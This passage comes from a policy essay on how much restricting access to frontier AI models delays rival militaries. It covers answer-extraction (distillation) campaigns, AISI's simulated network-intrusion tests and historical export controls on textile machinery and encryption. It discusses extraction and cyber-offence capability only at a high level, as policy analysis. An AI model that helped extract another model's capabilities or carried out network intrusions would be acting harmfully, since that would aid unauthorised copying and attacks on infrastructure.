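The evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese models is stronger than the evidence that extraction made those models useful to it. CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and surveillance. A Chinese company has worked on a DeepSeek-powered system with Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan. CNAS also fears that more capable models will help the hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which have broken into American infrastructure and telecommunications companies. The hacking concern is a prediction, and the Unit 61716 case doesn't show which of DeepSeek's abilities the system needed or where they came from.

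Some military tasks need very little from a frontier model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT using a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. No limit on Claude or GPT would have affected this project, because anyone could download the Llama model and the data was military.

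A team that did want answers from a leading American model might need even fewer examples. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers used 10,750. Even with its volume cut by 99%, a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak would collect that many in less than nine hours. So containment probably hardly matters for summarising reports, translating intercepted messages or writing propaganda.

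The delay could matter more for long, difficult operations. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. Planning and carrying out a whole intrusion takes abilities that a model is unlikely to gain from a few thousand copied answers, and a longer lag in gaining them would deny a military a capability it wants. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so a real operation would be harder still.

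The military value of a delay also depends on how quickly an army adopts software. A hacking unit can use a new model on the day it comes out. If a command system takes three years to test and install, getting its model two months late makes almost no difference. Delay therefore matters mostly in cyber operations, where defenders can use the extra months to prepare, and perhaps in research on new weapons.

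### Two earlier attempts to hold knowledge back

Britain tried to keep its textile technology from foreigners for about seventy years. Parliament banned exports of cotton-making machinery in 1774 and widened the ban in the 1780s, and other laws penalised skilled workers who took their trades abroad. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, memorised the designs and sailed for the United States in 1789. He had machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 21 years after Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769.

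The American merchants who hired Slater already owned copies of the machines but couldn't make them work properly because they lacked someone who knew how to build and run them. Later leaks were faster. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811 and had a power loom operating in Massachusetts within about three years. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the ban on machinery in 1843, by which time foreign competitors were building their own machines.

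American controls on encryption failed much sooner. In the early 1990s, the government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally allowed companies to export only weak versions, with 40-bit keys. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in the United States in 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet almost immediately. Investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Volunteers in Europe got a later version by scanning its code from printed books, which the export rules didn't cover.

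The weak export versions put their users at risk. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days by trying them in turn. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, but software around the world continued to support export-grade keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use them.

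Extraction from a deployed model falls somewhere between these cases. Britain exported cotton cloth while guarding the machines that made it, much as Anthropic sells answers while guarding the weights. But a laboratory can train a useful model on those answers, whereas a weaver in Rhode Island couldn't reconstruct a spinning frame from a bolt of cloth. Slater's employers also had to wait years for one man with the right experience, while Chinese laboratories already employ people who can train large models. We therefore can't use the 21-year lag to estimate how long secrecy could delay a rival now.

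Open weights resemble PGP more closely, because one published copy is enough for everyone. But PGP, released in 1991, remained useful for years, and foreigners needed to obtain it only once. An AI model falls behind within months, so a rival that wants to stay near the frontier has to extract from each new generation, and the provider gets another chance to stop it each time. That advantage disappears when the danger lies in one fixed ability, because a model that can already break into a hospital's unpatched computers will still be able to do so after better models exist.
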